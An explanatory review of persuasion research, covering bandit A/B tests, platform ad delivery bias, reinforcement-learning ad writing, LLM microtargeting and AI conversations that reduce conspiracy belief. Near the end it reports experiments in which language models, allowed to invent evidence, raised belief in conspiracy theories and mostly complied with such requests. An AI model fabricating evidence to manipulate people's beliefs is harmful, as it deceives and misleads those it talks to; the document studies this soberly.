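An ordinary A/B test gives every message the same share of participants throughout, even if some are clearly failing. A *bandit* test shifts participants toward the messages that seem to be working. The name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others to find out which it is.

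Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, explain a common method called *Thompson sampling*. Researchers first show each message to the same number of people. After each batch, they use the results so far to calculate the probability that each message is the best, and that probability becomes the message's share of the next batch. Suppose 12 of 50 people agree after reading message A and 6 of 50 after reading message B. If the researchers had no prior reason to favor either message, the probability that A is better is a little over 90%, so A gets that share of the next batch. B still gets a few readers, so its share can grow again if its poor start was bad luck.

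In simulations with nine messages and 1,000 participants, the method found the best message somewhat more often than a test with equal shares.

| Share of people each message persuades | Equal shares found the best | Thompson sampling found the best |
|---|---|---|
| One message 20%, eight 10% | 91% | 97% |
| One 20%, one 18%, seven 10% | 64% | 72% |
| One 11%, eight 10% | 18% | 19% |

When one message was clearly better, Thompson sampling also measured its success rate more precisely, because more people had received it. When the messages were nearly equal, the method often assigned more people to messages that were ahead early by chance, and it measured the best message less precisely than the ordinary test did. Political advertisements differ by small amounts, so their case is closer to the last row than to the first.

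The method has another weakness when researchers want to estimate a treatment effect. A control group usually performs worse than the best message, so the algorithm assigns few people to it. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore designed a version that keeps the control group about as large as the group receiving the leading message. They also found that most of the gain in precision comes from using two batches instead of one. Researchers can test everything in the first batch, then compare only the leading message and the control in the second.

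One experiment used standard Thompson sampling to test the wording of ballot measures on 1,000 online participants. Among eight versions of a "right-to-work" law, which bans compulsory union membership, one took an early lead and ended with a 91% probability of being the best. It opened by protecting "life, liberty, or property" and mentioned unions only later. About 93% of the people who saw it said they would vote for it, but an overall test could not rule out that wording made no difference. Ten versions of a minimum-wage proposal produced no clear winner. The versions also differed in what they proposed, so higher support for one does not show that its wording changed anyone's mind about the policy.

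Bandit tests need a different analysis because simple averages of their results can mislead. A message with an unlucky start gets few further participants, so its low average may never recover. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* explains that if support for a candidate rises during the experiment, the leading message looks better than it is because it gets most of its participants in the later, more favorable period. Researchers usually correct the averages by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to receive the message they got, but this can make the averages less precise.

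The goal of the experiment matters too. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, point out that standard bandit methods are designed to produce good outcomes among the people in the experiment. They developed *exploration sampling* for researchers who mainly want to choose the best option at the end.

In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) combined a bandit test with a retest. They wanted to reduce people's willingness to share false COVID-19 cures without discouraging them from sharing true information. Facebook users talked to a chatbot that showed them posts and asked whether they would share them. In the first stage, 4,761 people received one of 40 combinations of warnings, tips and other interventions. The bandit algorithm gave more weight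 to interventions that had worked for people with similar characteristics.

Adapting the assignments made little difference to the people in that stage. Their average score for sharing true rather than false posts was −0.445, and the researchers estimated that assigning people in equal numbers would have given −0.456. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that the algorithm initially favored some messages that only appeared to work better.

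The second stage assigned 10,531 new people to the most promising interventions or a control group. Fact-check labels and links to related articles had done best among the interventions attached to posts, but neither showed an effect in the retest. A short message asking people to think about accuracy reduced intended sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 4.2). Because this estimate came from new participants, the search in the first stage could not have inflated it.

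### Why tests on advertising platforms can mislead

The experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' archive used surveys that randomly assigned people to videos. Many advertisers instead use the A/B tools of platforms such as Facebook and Google. An advertiser may divide users at random between two advertisements, but the platform's algorithm still decides which users in each group see their group's advertisement. It targets people likely to respond, and those people may differ between the two advertisements. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this *divergent delivery* in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, and found it in a test they ran on a major platform.

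Divergent delivery can make the worse advertisement win. For example, if advertisement A has a higher click rate than B among both younger and older users, A can still have a lower click rate overall if the platform shows it mostly to older users, who click less often.

| | Click rate among younger users | Click rate among older users | Share shown to younger users | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
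| A | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |
| B | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |

B wins the test by 0.8 percentage points, but A would have won by 1 point if both had reached the same mix of people. Larger samples would not correct this, because the difference comes from who saw each advertisement, not from chance. Advertisers also can't correct it just by adjusting for age, because the algorithm may use information they never see.

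The result can still be useful to an advertiser who plans to run the advertisements on the same platform, where the algorithm will again choose the audience. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the researchers object to presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments. A researcher who wants to know which message is more persuasive needs to show each message to similar audiences.

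Better designs may reduce the problem. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) analyzes large datasets from Meta, which owns Facebook. The researchers report that advertisers can limit divergent delivery enough to compare advertisements meaningfully. They also found that Meta's "Lift" experiments, which measure an advertisement's effect against a group that does not get it, give valid results.

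### Training a model on past results

A company can use past results to train a model that writes new messages, instead of testing finished ones. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) did this for a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The existing tool used a small language model that imitated good examples. The researchers improved the model with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores.

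The scores came from a *reward model* that predicts which texts will attract clicks. To train it, the researchers collected cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same image, title and targeting settings. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. The language model then wrote new texts, and the training adjusted it to increase:

predicted score − β × distance from the original model − α × length

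The distance term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier writing, and the length term penalizes overly long advertisements. β and α set how much each penalty matters. The training data came from Meta's platform, so some texts may have scored well partly because the platform's algorithm showed them to more responsive people, even with identical targeting settings.

From February to April 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either the new model, called AdLlama, or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Because the experiment compared two AI tools, it does not show whether AdLlama writes better advertisements than people.

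Better writing may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 text variations on average over the ten weeks, compared with 16.8 for the others, while the number of advertisements was about the same. Meta's system favors the variations that perform best, so having more variations could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The experiment measures the combined effect of the model's suggestions, the advertisers' choices and the platform's delivery.

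Clicks are also a poor measure of persuasion. Jiang and colleagues use them as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to measure well. A person may click on a political advertisement out of curiosity, or because they already agree with it, and the click does not show what they would have believed without seeing the advertisement. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research finding that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A model trained on clicks may therefore get better at attracting attention but not at changing minds.

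## Do messages tailored to personal characteristics work better?

Microtargeting became a public worry after the 2016 US election, when many people learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at individual voters. The effect of those messages is still unclear. Researchers have since tested two ways of using personal data. One is to write several messages and use each person's characteristics to choose which one they see. The other is to give a person's profile to a writer, now usually a language model, and ask for a new message.

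Either method beats the best single message only if people differ in which message works best on them and the recorded characteristics predict those differences.

### Choosing among finished advertisements

In 2022, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether a campaign can use experiments to learn which advertisement works best on which people. According to MIT News' *Study*, they made video advertisements about two policies, a proposed immigration law and universal basic income. First, more than 23,000 people either watched one of the videos or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which video would work best on a person with particular characteristics.

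In the second stage, the researchers divided more than 5,000 people among a control group and three strategies: showing the video that had done best overall, a random video, or the video the model picked for that person. An ordinary A/B test would have selected the best overall video, so comparing it with the model's picks shows what personal data add to testing. Using new participants also guards against the winner's curse.

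The videos the model picked were as much as 70% more effective than the best single video. The best video's own effect was modest, though. If it raised support by 2 percentage points, the targeted videos would raise it by 3.4. The advantage was much weaker on one policy than on the other, and smaller still in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. With so few cases, 70% is better treated as an example of what targeting can achieve than as a typical gain.

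Choosing messages by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as choosing by up to four. MIT News gives no reason, but party may already capture most of the differences that matter for a political issue. It could also be that each added characteristic splits the first-stage sample into smaller groups, where chance differences are harder to tell from real ones.

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran a similar experiment six days before the 2020 presidential election, with five real advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The advertisements addressed clearly different audiences, such as gun owners and veterans, and none seemed likely to work better than all the others. First, 1,416 people each saw one advertisement chosen at random. A model trained on their answers then used nine personal characteristics to choose, for each of the next 845 people, the advertisement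 it predicted would hurt Biden most.

Across all voters, targeting had no detectable effect. Among people with no party who had not yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share who planned to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that 98% of this gain came from matching advertisements to people rather than from showing the stronger advertisements more often.

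These figures are fragile because they come from 586 people, and the result for vote intention loses statistical significance under another common analysis. Jacobs-Harukawa also assigned people by order of arrival instead of at random, showing randomly chosen advertisements to the earlier group and targeted ones to the later group. The switch took less than an hour and the two groups looked alike on the recorded traits, so this is a modest weakness. A larger one is that nobody received the best single advertisement, the obvious alternative for a campaign that does not want to collect personal data.

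### Writing a new message from a profile

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on the spot for people taking an online survey. Some participants got a message based on one to nine of their recorded attributes, which included age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a message based on false attributes, or a generic message written without any profile. The study had 8,587 participants, including a control group that read nothing. The table shows effects in percentage points of support, relative to the control group.

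| Issue | Generic message | Correct profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, messages written from a correct profile did no better than generic ones. The estimate favors the generic messages by 1.37 points, and the reported P-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points in favor of the generic messages to about 0.8 in favor of the tailored ones. The result is therefore consistent with a small benefit from this kind of tailoring, but not with a large one. On sanctions and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones.

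Tailoring messages to more attributes did not make them measurably more persuasive either. Each additional attribute changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was more useful than the others.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that whether personalization can help matters less than which method works best and by how much, because a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without. This reasoning holds if the persuader knows what each option will do. GPT-4 could have ignored the profiles and written the generic message, but it was instructed to use them, and on two issues it chose worse arguments as a result.

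### What is the tailored message compared with?

The NATO results show how the choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. If Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only correct and false profiles, they would have found that correct tailoring made a message almost six times as effective. Compared with the generic message, it made the message a third less effective. The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic:

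correct − false = (correct − generic) + (generic − false)

For NATO, messages based on a correct profile scored 4.66 higher than messages based on a false one, but 2.75 lower than generic messages. The whole advantage over the false profile arose because false-profile messages scored 7.41 lower than generic ones. A campaign would rarely send people messages written for somebody else, so it should care about the difference between correct-profile and generic messages.

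Several studies that report gains from matching messages to personality compare matched messages with mismatched ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, studied *openness to experience*, the personality trait of seeking out new things. A language model scored real political advertisements from Facebook on how much they would appeal to people high in this trait. Participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5 and took a personality test.

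Ratings fell as the distance between the person's openness and the advertisement's grew, by 0.07 per standard deviation in a sample of 440 people and by 0.08 in a sample of about 800. No participant saw a version written for everyone, so the result does not show how a well-matched advertisement compares with a well-made general one.

These advertisements also differed in what they argued for. Openness is related to political views, so open people may have rated some advertisements higher because they agreed with the content. Simchon and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their next two studies by having GPT-3 and then ChatGPT rewrite the same advertisements for people high or low in openness, so that both versions made the same case. The matching effect shrank to 0.01 for GPT-3, which was not statistically significant, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Agreement with the content may account for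 part of the drop, but the AI versions may also have differed less in style than the original advertisements.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had participants directly compare messages that matched and mismatched their personality. GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and participants rated on a single scale which was more effective. Among 471 participants, a one standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverted version. Openness and conscientiousness showed similar patterns, but agreeableness did not.

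A question of this form gives people no way to say they prefer a general advertisement. An extravert who prefers the lively version to the quiet one might have liked an ordinary iPhone advertisement just as much. Matz and colleagues found significant matching effects in 20 of 33 tests across a wide range of subjects, including exercise and climate policy. Their work is good evidence that language models can write for a personality type, but it does not show whether a campaign would gain from having them do so.

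*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared how different readers rated the same advertisement. Each of 400 people saw a one-line advertisement for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 or a human had written it for people high in openness or for people high in neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood. Readers high in openness gave the AI's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, and other readers gave it 3.71. Readers high in neuroticism rated the AI's neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than other readers did, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers high in openness may have given higher ratings because they like new phones more, not because the advertisement was tailored to them.

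In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues tested untailored advertisements. They showed 800 people pairs of phone advertisements, one made by AI and one by humans, with the same general appeal, such as expert authority or popularity. People preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. This shows that an untailored advertisement can be hard to beat, but not that general appeals work better than personal ones, because the second experiment also used newer models and added AI-generated images.

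### Ratings are not changes of mind

The personality studies mostly asked people to judge messages, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts asked people what they thought about the policy and compared their answers with those of a control group. These two measures can give different results, since a person can find an advertisement persuasive because they already agree with it, and a message can change someone's mind without impressing them.

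Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. At that size, ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions. The correlation is also across people, while choosing between messages requires a correlation across messages. Agreeable participants might rate every advertisement highly and also report warmer attitudes afterward, which would produce a correlation even if the ratings could not identify the better advertisement.

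*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) discusses this objection and cites more recent evidence against it. In one randomized study, the anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive also did more to reduce their inclination to vape, measured much later. Ratings therefore carry some information about real effects, but nobody can convert a difference of 0.03 on a rating scale into votes or opinions.

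Simchon and colleagues estimate that of every 100,000 people who see an advertisement, 2,490 more would be persuaded if it matched their openness perfectly instead of missing it by a typical amount. They count people as persuaded if they give a rating above the middle of the scale. The calculation does not include people's opinions before they saw the advertisement, so it cannot show how many opinions would change.

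### Personal data in live debates

A profile might be more useful in an argument than in a single text. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The study also grouped topics into three levels by how strongly people felt about them, which made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

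Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Debating GPT-4 with access to personal data, rather than a person without it, raised the odds of ending in greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 30% of people who debated a human ended up on the opponent's side of the scale. Their odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Raising these odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of about 44%. In this example, the 81.2% increase in odds raises the share by 14 percentage points. It does not mean that 81% of people changed their minds.

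Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the same estimate converted from odds of 1.812 to 1. This percentage is for comparisons of one debate against GPT-4 with one against a human, excluding those in which the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the estimated advantage is 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

Part of that advantage exists because people in every other condition tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Making a case may have strengthened their belief in it. The experiment also had no group that skipped the debate, so it compares GPT-4 with a human opponent rather than with no debate.

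Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% relative to a human, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%. Humans who received the data did no better than humans who did not. GPT-4's advantage over humans was significant only when it had the data, but establishing that the data made it more persuasive requires directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this direct comparison was significant, with a P-value of 0.04. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a P-value of 0.07. They now write that the comparison cannot conclusively establish that personalization adds any advantage. The effect could still be large, but the experiment was too small to tell.

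Other evidence makes a large gain less likely. GPT-4's arguments were similar in length, tone and analytical style whether or not it had the personal data, although they may have differed in substance. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from customizing messages, and a much larger study by the UK AI Security Institute found an average gain of 0.43 percentage points from personalization.

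### Do warnings remove the advantage?

If tailored messages work because people don't notice the tailoring, pointing it out should make the messages less persuasive. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, all with unusually high or low openness scores. Each participant rated five political advertisements that fitted their personality poorly and ten that fitted it well. A pop-up before five of the well-fitting ones warned participants that the text seemed to be written in a style meant to appeal to them.

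| Study | Poor match | Good match | Good match with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The figures are average ratings out of 5. In all three studies, well-matched advertisements kept most of their advantage after the warning. Similarly, when Matz and colleagues told participants that an AI had written the iPhone advertisements for particular personalities, the participants' preferences did not detectably change.

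Carrella and colleagues go further and conclude that the warning had practically no effect, because its estimated effects all fell within 0.126 points of zero. That margin is wide given that the advantage of a good match was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning could remove more than half of the advantage and still count as having no effect. In Study 2b, the warning removed more than a third of it. The studies show that this warning doesn't eliminate the advantage, but they are weaker evidence that it does nothing.

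The setting may also have made the tailoring seem harmless. Participants knew that the personality data came from surveys they had answered, and people object more when a company infers their traits from what they do online.

### Field studies on Facebook

Clicks and purchases record what people do, so they avoid the problem with ratings. In 2017, an earlier team led by Matz reported three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched people's extraversion or openness attracted up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. These figures are much more striking than the small differences in the rating studies.

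Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's advertising system had not randomly assigned users to the advertisements. The matched and mismatched versions may therefore have reached different kinds of people, a problem Braun and Schwartz later called divergent delivery. Matz's team replied to the objection that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain the results.

Delivery could explain the whole pattern only if the algorithm had shown the matched advertisements to better prospects than the mismatched ones in one experiment after another, which would seldom happen by chance alone. But an algorithm might find responsive people more easily when an advertisement already suits its audience, making a small real effect look large. The experiments support some benefit from matching in consumer advertising, but they do not show how much of it the messages themselves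 caused. Even a trustworthy estimate would apply to buying products, which people can do without changing their opinions.

### Why the gains may be small

To see how much differences between people matter, suppose the effect of a message on a person is the sum of three parts: the average effect M, the message's general quality, and its fit with that person. Let T be the standard deviation of quality across messages and U the standard deviation of fit. Let r be the correlation between the fit that a persuader predicts from personal data and the true fit. If quality and fit follow bell curves and the persuader knows each message's quality, the expected effects of choosing from n messages are:

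best single message: M + T·c(n)

best message for each person: M + √(T² + r²U²)·c(n)

Here c(n) is the same multiplier as for the winner of an A/B test, 1.54 for ten messages. If T is 0.5 percentage points, as for the advertisements in the lower races of 2020, the best single advertisement of ten gains 0.77 points over the average one. If fit also varies as much as quality, a persuader who could predict fit perfectly would gain 1.09 points. With r = 0.3, the gain is 0.80 points, only 0.03 more than with no personal data. Better data that raised r to 0.4 would add another 0.03 points, too little for most experiments to detect.

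A gain as large as Tappin and colleagues' 70% therefore requires bigger differences between people, or better predictions, than this example assumes. Some issues may meet that condition, especially if a campaign's advertisements make quite different arguments to different groups. Jacobs-Harukawa deliberately chose advertisements like that.

Most evidence indicates that people respond to political messages in similar ways. Coppock and colleagues found that voters differed little in how they reacted to advertisements, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite other research in which messages moved demographic groups by similar amounts. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalyzed data from a personality-targeting study and found that the effect of personalization was far smaller than the differences between advertisements and between people's general tendencies to rate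 them highly. A campaign with a limited budget may gain more by finding a better advertisement for everyone than by tailoring its messages. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) similarly concludes that broad appeals can shift attitudes on climate policy without campaigns having to emphasize different things to different people.

Demographic data are also a poor guide to why a person holds a view. Two people of the same age, party and religion may both oppose NATO, one because of its cost and the other because they fear being drawn into a war. A writer who knows only what they have in common cannot tell which argument to answer. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also misrepresent what a group believes, or write as if everyone in it held the most common opinion. Readers could then find the message stereotyped or off-putting.

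Inferring someone's reasons from a profile is unnecessary if the persuader can simply ask for them, as in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study.

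## How did conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories mostly failed. A meta-analysis cited by Costello and colleagues found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, though many of the attempts reached people who may not have believed the theory. Many psychologists think people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty or control, and so ignore evidence against them. Costello and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation, that believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a prepared rebuttal may answer points that a particular believer never cared about.

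### The steps of the 2024 experiment

After each participant described a theory and the evidence for it, GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, accepted the summary as accurate and rated it at 50 or above.

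About 60% of these people then discussed their theory with the model, which tried to talk them out of it. The other 40%, the control group, chatted with the model about the American medical system, whether they preferred cats or dogs, or their experiences with firefighters. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

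Within each study, everyone in the treated group talked to the same model, with the same goal and instructions on how to behave, for the same number of rounds. The participants' descriptions and ratings differed, as did the conversations. GPT-4 Turbo could not search the internet. Its replies had no length limit and often ran to hundreds of words.

The researchers did not compare alternative replies or train the model on which answers change minds, and the model retained nothing from one participant to the next. The experiment therefore measures what a general-purpose model achieved with fairly simple instructions.

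### How much belief fell, and for how long

After correcting errors in their data, the researchers had complete ratings from 2,044 believers and still estimated the reduction at about 20%. The more detailed figures below come from the original article.

In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points further in the treated group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The second study left out an opening questionnaire about 15 popular theories, which might have reminded people of theories they would not have named otherwise.

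In the first study, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most treated participants still rated their theory at 50 or higher. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4.

The sociologist Jaron Harambam told Semafor that the relatively small change in deeply held beliefs shows how much social and political factors matter. The psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that the researchers had confused the cure with the cause. Sutton's point is sound, since people who adopted a belief to meet a psychological need could still abandon it when shown good evidence. The experiment shows that many believers respond to arguments, but it cannot show why they adopted the theory.

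Participants in the first study rated their belief in their theory again after 10 days and after two months, and the researchers found no significant change since the end of the conversation. By two months, about 32% of the treated group had dropped out. If all of them had returned to their original belief while the others kept the full 16.8-point effect, the average effect would still be about 11 points. The researchers' own check of this kind gave 12.7 points.

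The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories that participants had not discussed. On the 15-item questionnaire, after the researchers removed any item that matched the participant's own theory, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that participants had initially rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. Some of that fall was to be expected, because unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by lower ones. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points at two months.

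### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern to alert readers to problems with the article while it evaluated them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described. A mistake in the code that merged the data files had also added spurious rows to the public dataset.

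The authors' version of the article listed 774 people in the first study and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327, but its abstract gave the total as 2,190. In September 2026, the researchers released correction files as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. These files contain 748 people who passed the screening in the first study and 1,346 in the second, which is 3% and 13% fewer than the article listed.

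According to the researchers, the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and size. Their revised abstract also keeps the claims about persistence and other conspiracy beliefs. The screening took place before the conversations, so mistakes in it would mainly affect which people the results describe and would be less likely to make the treated and control groups differ. The effect of the merging error is harder to judge without new data.

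The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article gives no sample or effect sizes, so the experiments support the existence of the effect but provide little evidence of its size.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, and recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Belief in theories about the pandemic fell by 7.1 points after a conversation with the AI and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. The 7.9-point difference is clearly above zero but smaller than the 11.8 points Costello and colleagues originally reported for pandemic theories.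 Ballot's team suggests that health beliefs are harder to change because they matter more to people personally.

### The evidence and the messenger

A conversation with GPT-4 combines facts, attention, politeness and the novelty of arguing with a machine. To separate the effects of some of these, *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) compared eight versions of the debunking conversation among 1,297 people. Belief fell in versions where the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked them to debate it, or had the model keep its explanations short. It also fell when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

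Belief in conspiracy theories did not fall when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. These participants still talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, so the conversation and the attempt to persuade cannot explain the effect without the evidence. Finding out whether the same evidence would work as well in a written article requires a separate comparison.

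The other versions all worked, but brevity or open debate could have changed the size of the effect somewhat without the experiment detecting it. An even split would put about 160 people in each version. If changes in belief varied with a standard deviation of about 17 points, as they did in Ballot and colleagues' AI group, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be almost 4 points.

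People may also accept facts from a machine that they would reject from a person, for instance because admitting doubt to a machine is less embarrassing. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", though GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write in a more human style made a significant difference to how much belief fell.

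Belief fell by 10 points among the 506 participants who discussed a conspiracy theory. It fell by 5 points among the other 449, who had named a different kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Every participant had a debunking conversation, so these are changes over time, not differences from a control group. Two possible reasons for the smaller effect are that the conversations had only two rounds and that the participants came from Lucid, a survey marketplace whose members tend to be less attentive. Costello and colleagues had found an effect of 11 points in a supplementary experiment with Lucid participants.

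When asked about the conversation afterward, 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Ballot and colleagues used a stronger deception, with invented backstories, delays and spelling mistakes, and found that the human label nearly doubled the effect, to about 13 points.

The human label's advantage may be partly an artifact of who was excluded. Ballot's team excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving about 182 in the human-label group, but made no matching exclusion in the AI-label group. People who doubt what they are told may also be harder to persuade. If the beliefs of those 87 had not changed at all, the average reduction in belief for the human label would have been about 9 points, close to the 7 points for the AI label. Both experiments are still evidence against the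 idea that debunking works because people know the messenger is a machine.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations also reduced belief in theories about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. These conversations took place soon after the events, when little evidence was available. The researchers had considered that a model without clear counterevidence might instead point out how little evidence supports the theory, or encourage critical thinking.

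Tailoring arguments to a person's values does not seem to add much to the effect of tailoring facts to their claim. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One AI tailored its information to the participant's specific claim, and another also tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

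### Can the same method spread conspiracy theories?

In the 2024 experiment, the model had good evidence for its arguments. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading. A model allowed to lie might be less persuasive, because false claims are easier to rebut, or more persuasive, because it can invent evidence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people let the researchers compare the two directions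 without also comparing committed believers with committed skeptics.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points. Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
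| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, unless the researchers required it to be accurate. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model complied with 97% of requests to promote a theory. Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that argued against them, and its arguments as stronger.

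Because these experiments had no control group, the separate effects of arguing for and against a theory are less certain than their total. In the first experiment, the two groups' changes in belief differed by 25.7 points, and random assignment makes that a sound estimate of the total. Attributing 13.6 of those points to arguing for the theory assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If it would have fallen by one point anyway, the effect of arguing for the theory would be 14.6 points and the effect of arguing against it 11.1. Control groups in earlier experiments had changed little, so the error is probably small, but it could be large enough to obscure a modest difference between the two effects.

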